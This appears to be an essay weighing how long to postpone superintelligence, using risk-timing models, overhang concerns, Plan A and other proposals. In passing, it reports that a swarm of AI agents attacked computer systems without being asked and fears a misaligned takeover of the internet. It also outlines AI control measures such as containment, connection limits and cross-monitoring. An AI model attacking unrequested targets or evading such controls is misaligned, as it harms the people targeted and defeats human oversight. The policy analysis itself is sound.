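Some people who fear superintelligence would still regard a permanent ban as a disaster. Bostrom defines an existential disaster as one that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops anything close to the full range of possible technology.

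Whether a ban on superintelligence would cause such stagnation depends on how much people could achieve without superintelligence. They might still cure most diseases and settle other planets, only more slowly. But if the best possible futures require minds far more capable than ours, a permanent ban would rule out those futures, however well people lived under it. Goertzel also considers permanent or very long limits on new technology undesirable, which is why his original Nanny has a deadline.

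Another objection to a world authority is that it could become tyrannical. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one. He argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, which is why his guesses depend so heavily on the number of countries.

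A world authority could in theory enforce the ban and leave people free in other ways. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could be safe from revolution and still let people change its policies by voting. But a ban that voters could repeal would last only as long as they supported it. Preventing repeal would put at least one policy beyond democratic control, and the same means could be used to protect other policies.

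One case for never building superintelligence comes from the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could give small groups enormous destructive power, and that self-copying machines might escape control. He recommended giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. Goertzel replies that Joy and other advocates of giving up technology have no practical way to achieve it, because if some powerful countries stopped, others would see an opportunity.

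The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence, because people could not fully understand or predict a mind so much more capable than their own, and so could not prove that it was safe. He has compared a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, since it would have to avoid every catastrophic mistake for as long as it existed. If he is right, waiting for better safety research is pointless, and only a permanent ban would be enough.

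This argument has the same gap as the argument that every ban must fail eventually, because the yearly risk of a catastrophe might fall fast enough that one never happens. Yampolskiy could reply that people couldn't know whether the risk was falling. Chalmers's answer is different: somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, so it would be better if the first one were benign. This assumes that a permanent ban would fail, so it can't persuade anyone who expects one to succeed.

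In *Enough* (2003), the environmentalist Bill McKibben argues that technologies such as genetic enhancement and advanced robotics could take away the effort and limits that give human achievements their meaning. For example, a runner whose parents had chosen genes for endurance might not know whether a victory was really his own. On this view, even a perfectly safe superintelligence might leave people with nothing important to do.

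Others reply that people have found meaning in very different circumstances, and that the sick and poor would lose more from a ban than the comfortable would. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI designed as a tool could provide most of the benefits people want. If so, people would give up much less by never building superintelligence.

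People can lift a ban if they later decide it was a mistake, but they may be unable to undo superintelligence. This is a good reason to renew a ban for as long as the danger lasts, but not to make it impossible to repeal. Anyone who wants to bind all future generations needs a stronger argument, such as Yampolskiy's claim that superintelligence can never be safe or McKibben's fear of what even safe superintelligence would take away.

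## What would a long postponement be worth, and what would it change?

Most proposals for a halt would lift it once people knew how to build superintelligence safely, but waiting has its own risks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that a delay affects in opposite ways. State risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts, and step risk comes once, with a particular change. A patient with heart disease faces both. The disease could kill him on any day, so his risk adds up while he waits for an operation. The operation endangers him only once, and it may be safer next year if surgeons improve.

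Building superintelligence would be a step risk, meaning one incurred once, during the transition. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are state risks, which accumulate for as long as the world is exposed to them, and a safe superintelligence might largely remove them. A delay makes humanity safer only while it reduces the step risk by more than it adds in state risk.

### When does waiting stop paying?

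Let p be the launch risk, the chance that building superintelligence today would end in catastrophe. Suppose safety research lowers p by a proportion s each year. Suppose also that humanity has a chance m each year of destroying itself in some other way, and that a successful launch would end that danger.

Waiting one more year lowers the launch risk by about s × p. It also adds a risk of about m × (1 − p) that an unrelated catastrophe prevents a launch that would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile while the reduction is larger than the added risk. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, at p = m/(s + m).

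For example, suppose the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its value each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Waiting for the first year cuts the launch risk by about five percentage points, while the background risk lowers the overall chance of success by a twentieth of a point. Waiting continues to improve that chance until the launch risk reaches about 1 per cent, which takes about 39 years. A wait of that length gives humanity about a 95 per cent chance of surviving both dangers, compared with 50 per cent if it launches at once. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, waiting stops helping after about 17 years, at a launch risk of 9 per cent, and the overall chance of success is about 77 per cent.

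In this model, which Binder published in 2021, both very fast and very slow research shorten the best delay. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent, the best delay is about 11 years if research lowers the launch risk at a rate of 50 per cent a year, and about 170 years if the rate is 1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, there is no reason to wait, because the background risk cancels the gain from the start.

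If the background risk stays above some fixed level, the rule always leads to a launch eventually, because humanity would be certain to destroy itself if it waited for ever. A ban with a constant failure rate is certain to fail for the same reason. But if people made the world safer so quickly that the background risks of all future years added up to only 0.1, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving without superintelligence. If nobody could reduce the risk of a launch below 20 per cent, launching would then never be worth the risk, at least for someone who cared only about survival. A permanent ban therefore makes most sense in a world that is steadily becoming safer in other ways.

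Governments and companies may also weigh their own survival instead of humanity's. A government that sees a 1 per cent chance each year of defeat or revolution would launch once the risk of launching fell to 9 per cent, while the rest of the world would prefer it to wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent. Binder points out that safety research could then do harm by lowering the risk enough for such a government to launch too early.

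### The interests of people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies a similar model to individual lives. He counts only people already alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that a launch kills everyone immediately, launching now gives people more expected years than never launching as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

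This threshold compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't justify launching today at a risk of 96 per cent. If people can choose the date, waiting for safer methods is often better. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to 19 per cent. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is under ten years. It is longer only if the starting risk is very high and research reduces it rather slowly.

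Other assumptions move the date without changing this pattern. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before, the nine-year delay grows to nearly 12 years, because distant centuries of life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the delay falls to under seven years. Making that life thousands of times better would shorten the delay only a little more, because by then the chance of living to see it is what matters.

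Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Once advanced AI exists, safety researchers can test it directly and use it in their work, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which findings will carry over. He expects their progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, then fast for perhaps a year, and much slower later. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means developing the technology quickly and pausing just before full deployment, usually for months or a few years. A company with a lead could pause alone and let its rivals catch up, but Bostrom notes that any lead today is only a few months.

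The best date also differs from person to person. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, roughly the risk for an 80-year-old in a rich country, would want to wait about four years in the running example. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a risky launch and less time to wait for a safe one, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay.

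If we count only people alive now, postponing an intelligence explosion by a century is nearly as bad as preventing it permanently, because almost none of them would live to benefit. This would change if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

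### Objections to Bostrom's figures

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's estimate of the yearly risk of death is much too high. Bostrom gets 2.5 per cent by assuming people have 40 years left to live and spreading the risk evenly over those years, but only about 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is 0.75 per cent. The figures differ partly because the world's population is fairly young, so most of the deaths are decades away. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for a delay of a few years, although it would become too low over several decades as today's population aged.

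For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith uses a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent a century. The table applies the waiting rule to each figure, with a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Whose survival counts | Background risk per year | Launch risk when waiting stops paying | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, by Bostrom's estimate | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
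| Humanity, in a more dangerous world | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| People now alive, by Carlsmith's estimate | 0.75% | 7% | 20 years |
| Humanity, by Carlsmith's estimate | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |

Carlsmith argues that another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the launch risk by somewhere between a tenth of a percentage point and one point. He doesn't claim that anyone knows how quickly the risk would fall, but he expects research to achieve this reduction easily for at least a few years. He calls ignoring future people a glaring moral omission and would give them a lot of weight.

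If we count future people, the lost time itself hardly matters. If humanity could have a good future lasting a billion years, a delay of a thousand years would use up only a millionth of it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this point of view, even very long delays could be right if they made survival more likely. The main drawback of delay is then the background risk, which might not stay at 0.1 per cent. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long halt is that existing AI systems might help people make biological weapons while the halt delayed the superintelligence that could defend against them.

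He also criticises advocates who want a halt even if the launch risk is 1 per cent or less, or who would lift it only after a formal proof of safety. In the last row of the table, waiting stops being worthwhile when the launch risk falls to 1 per cent. Anyone who wants to wait longer has to argue that the background risk is lower than in that row, that research is faster, or that something besides survival matters.

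In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects more to what Bostrom leaves out than to his arithmetic. He argues that most people care about what happens after their death and would never accept a large chance of being killed within a few years in return for living to 1,000. He is especially troubled that in some of Bostrom's cases the best policy is to launch immediately despite a 95 per cent risk. In the simplest version of the model, launching at that risk is best only if waiting would hardly reduce it.

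Häggström also thinks that a launch would need people's consent. He accepts that requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban, so he suggests a solid majority of the world's population instead. Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper, although he does say that its results don't by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström considers that disclaimer too convenient, because policymakers may read the conclusion and ignore the limits. A defender of Bostrom could reply that a halt also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to it. But those people would die of causes they already faced, whereas a launch would expose everyone to a new danger, including people who were content to wait.

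### Does a delay have to last?

Research done during a halt would make the launch safer even though the halt would eventually collapse. The collapse is the starting point of many arguments against a halt, but it therefore matters less than it seems.

Suppose that a halt fails at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and that somebody launches superintelligence as soon as it fails. The launch risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Some halts would fail in the first year, when the risk was still close to 50 per cent, and others would last for decades. The average risk at launch is the starting risk multiplied by f/(f + s), where f is the rate at which halts fail and s is the rate at which the risk falls. Both rates are 10 per cent here, so the average is half of 50 per cent, or 25 per cent.

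So a halt that nobody expects to last, and whose end nobody can predict, would halve the danger. Even a halt with a failure rate of 50 per cent a year would lower the average launch risk to 42 per cent. These figures leave out background risk, but adding 0.1 per cent a year makes little difference. Humanity's chance of coming through safely is then 74 per cent with the first halt, compared with 50 per cent without it.

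A halt certain to last exactly ten years would still be better than the fragile one, which lasts ten years on average. It would bring the launch risk down to 18 per cent instead of 25, because the fragile halt can fail early, when the risk is highest.

The calculation also assumes that every year of research helps a little. If the only useful project took 25 years and was worthless until finished, a halt with a 10 per cent failure rate would have only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting long enough.

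### What would be different when development resumed?

We have assumed so far that the launch risk falls steadily throughout the delay. It might not, because a halt changes the conditions under which development resumes.

The best-known worry is overhang. Suppose a treaty stops large training runs for five years but lets people keep making chips and doing research. Suppose also that each year the stock of chips doubles and better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability. When the treaty ends, developers will have 32 times as many chips, and their methods will be 32 times as efficient, which together amount to about a thousandfold increase in computation. A single training run could then use much of that increase. Without the treaty, it would have come over five years, and people could have learned from each generation of AI before building the next.

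A result from 2012 gives this worry some support. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the main image-recognition contest and cut the best error rate from about 26 per cent the year before to about 15. Their basic method was decades old, and they trained the network on two graphics cards made for video games. Few researchers had tried combining the method with that much computing power, although no ban had prevented it.

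A moratorium on nuclear testing ended even more abruptly. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with very little warning, and within about two months it had set off dozens of bombs, including the most powerful ever tested. A government that expects a halt to fail has a reason to prepare for its end, and its rivals may not have prepared.

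But a halt can also end in an orderly way. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which allowed most of the work to resume and required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. No known disaster followed. This was a much easier case, because the scientists mostly trusted each other and no country expected to win a war with the results.

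There are also technical reasons to expect a smaller jump. Manufacturers would have little reason to make AI chips that nobody was allowed to use. Many improvements in methods show their value only in large training runs, so researchers limited to small experiments might miss them. If a halt froze the stock of chips and slowed the improvement of methods to 10 per cent a year, the thousandfold increase in the example would shrink to a factor of 1.6. The danger of a jump therefore depends mainly on what the treaty restricts, and a treaty that covered only the largest training runs would be the most likely to cause one.

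AI systems that can do research make overhang more dangerous than it was a few years ago. When only people could improve AI, idle chips could be used to train models but couldn't replace researchers. Now the same chips could run large numbers of automated researchers as soon as the halt ended.

A long halt may also change who leads. It gives weaker competitors time to catch up, and improved methods could bring in many new ones. Carlsmith worries that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian governments. Plan A, a proposal for a ten-year delay, calls for many companies in many countries to catch up, to reduce the risk that a single winner takes over the world. Whether catching up is good or bad depends on which of these outcomes seems worse. Either way, a former leader can no longer slow down alone at the last moment, when Bostrom thinks a pause would help most.

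A long postponement could leave institutions better or worse prepared. People might use the time to write laws, train inspectors and work out how to share the gains from AI. But Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide that the warnings had been foolish and refuse to pause again. If it exempted military projects, it could move AI development into secret programmes run with less concern for safety. A recession might make countries more hostile to each other. Carlsmith adds that technical knowledge about safety rarely gets lost, but that power could easily become more concentrated during a pause.

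In the earlier example, the fragile halt cut the average launch risk from 50 per cent to 25. These changes would cancel that entire reduction if they made a launch after the collapse twice as dangerous as a planned launch at the same date. If they made it one and a half times as dangerous, the average risk would be about 38 per cent.

Bostrom also describes how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Officials might postpone superintelligence each time a planned date arrives, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps putting it off because the discomfort is immediate. This could also happen without any weakness of will if the people in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent such repeated delays, but a single global authority would have no competitors.

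### What would people do with the time?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks people who called for a slowdown in 2023 had no good answer to this question. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares studying the safety of that year's models to learning human psychology from bacteria, because the models could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone very well. He says today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong. He now believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

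He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

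Amodei proposes three steps. First, leading companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether the companies kept their promises. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. They would need help from governments because some kinds of cooperation are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones. He says none of this means halting technical progress.

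The waiting rule shows how optimistic he has to be about safety research. If that research lowered the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, two more years would reduce a 50 per cent risk only to 41 per cent. To reduce it to 10 per cent in that time, researchers would have to more than halve the risk every year.

Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The other signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control how fast automated AI research advances. They wanted the ability to slow down, but set no date or length for a slowdown. Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing will work only if it is international,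 and that doing it badly could make matters worse.

Plan A, set out the same month in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is more specific. In this detailed scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain in their announcement that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They recommend the agreement rather than predict it, but they do try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports their view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

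The scenario isn't a complete halt. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a blogger who wrote parts of it, the plan works roughly like this:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate about 98.5 per cent of the existing ones.
2. They move these chips to data centres that both sides can inspect.
3. They set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it together, at the same rate.
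4. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans.
5. They use huge numbers of these systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Because the limit rises gradually, less unused progress builds up than during a complete halt. Nobody has to assume that the genius-level systems are trustworthy, because companies would keep them in secure data centres, limit their connections so that copying one out would take decades, and have AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything they did. The blogger accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

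Plan A also addresses a problem Carlsmith raises about how a halt could end. Somebody has to judge when the next step is safe, and an international body would have to study each country's most valuable secrets to do that. Carlsmith doubts that the United States would show them to inspectors who might be working for China. Plan A would make all AI research public, so there would be few secrets to steal. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should share "everything but the model weights".

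This openness would also help anyone with hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the authors' estimate that a project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That estimate holds only if the project progresses much more slowly than the industry has. If methods improved threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, in less than four years the project could match what the full stock of chips could do at the start. It would still have to get from there to superintelligence with few chips for experiments, but published research could supply many of the methods.

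Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons not to wait past 2040. The biggest is that the agreement might collapse, followed by the fear of hidden chips, the steady improvement of technology, and the chance of some other catastrophe. All four suggest a delay of years or decades, not centuries. The blogger adds that these dangers would be much smaller once trustworthy AI systems had final control over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. If those systems then wanted until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would let them have it.

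Fear of a collapse justifies hurrying only if a launch after the collapse would be more dangerous than a planned one. Otherwise, people would lose nothing by waiting, because the collapse would only force them to do what they could have done anyway. In the running example, which has a background risk of 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent failure rate, the best plan is to launch after about 39 years. If a collapse would make the launch 50 per cent more dangerous, the best wait falls to about 32 years, provided the agreement lasts that long. If a collapse would double the danger, it is best not to wait at all. Plan A could still favour a ten-year delay, because it predicts that AI researchers will lower the risk much faster than 10 per cent a year. To cut the risk from 50 per cent to 1 per cent in ten years, research would have to remove about a third of the remaining risk every year.

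Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the extra decade is meant for solving alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), spreading AI's power widely and keeping the whole process reversible. The authors admit they are unsure of much of this. In *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) called for more research on whether the plan was feasible or even desirable, and for equally detailed scenarios of competing plans.

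Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much longer delay. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, and Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty would have no time limit. But they don't seem to want humanity to go without superintelligence forever. They recommend using the time to make people more intelligent until some can solve alignment, a proposal that appears in material published alongside the book and that both Bostrom and Carlsmith discuss. They think today's researchers, however brilliant, are too likely to believe in a plan that will fail.

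Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human brains. Scientists would have to develop the methods, create the enhanced people, and then wait for them to do the research at the speed of human thought. If the enhancement were genetic and began with embryos, they would need about another 20 years to grow up. Copying human brains into computers could be faster once it worked, because people could run many copies at high speed, but Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far off. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Enhanced humans might also want power for themselves, which could recreate some of the danger the project was meant to remove.

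| Proposal | Length of delay | Who would make superintelligence safe | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | An extra year or two | Researchers studying current models | Very fast progress in safety research |
| Bostrom | Usually months or a few years | Researchers testing a finished system before release | Developers being able to stop at the last moment |
| Plan A | About ten years | AI as capable as the best humans, under guard | The agreement lasting and the guards succeeding |
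| Yudkowsky and Soares | No fixed limit, probably decades | People with enhanced intelligence | The ban lasting for a generation or more |

All four expect people to build superintelligence eventually, or at least hope they can. They disagree mainly about how quickly research can lower the launch risk and who can do that research. Yudkowsky and Soares think ordinary researchers would make almost no progress, so a short delay would be nearly worthless. Amodei thinks the next two years of research could be extremely productive, so a delay of decades would sacrifice a great deal for little extra safety.

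### How have governments responded?

Governments have done much less than these proposals would require. President Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that the task force commissioned a report at its first meeting on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The task force also told the official Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. These measures could help a government decide whether to slow AI down, but they would not slow it themselves. As of early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to delay superintelligence.

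Kokotajlo and Larsen expected resistance. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy even if its audience probably wouldn't listen.

### Is it futile to try?

Many people who fear superintelligence have dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, finds this strange. In her AI Impacts essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she makes fun of people who think they might build a machine powerful enough to turn the world into a paradise, but who consider it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of human beings. She has no strong view about whether any particular attempt to slow AI would be a good idea, but she argues that "probably" is a more sensible first guess than "of course not", and that people should think carefully about the many possible methods before rejecting them all.

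Carlsmith similarly warns against judging what is possible from the current political mood, which could change quickly as AI begins to transform people's lives. His example, borrowed from Yudkowsky and Soares, is the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money because they believed the danger justified it.

An attempt can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. Suppose a campaign has a 5 per cent chance of achieving the fragile halt described above, which lowers the average launch risk from 50 per cent to 25. On average, the campaign lowers the risk by 1.25 percentage points, which is equivalent to saving 100 million of the eight billion people now alive.

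But this assumes that a failed campaign does no harm. If the campaign has a 19 in 20 chance of failing, and failure would raise the launch risk by more than about 1.3 percentage points, the campaign makes people less safe on average. Failure might raise the risk by discrediting later warnings or by persuading governments that AI is worth racing for. Bostrom considers both plausible. Someone who thinks a halt is unlikely therefore has to account for the harm a failed attempt could do.
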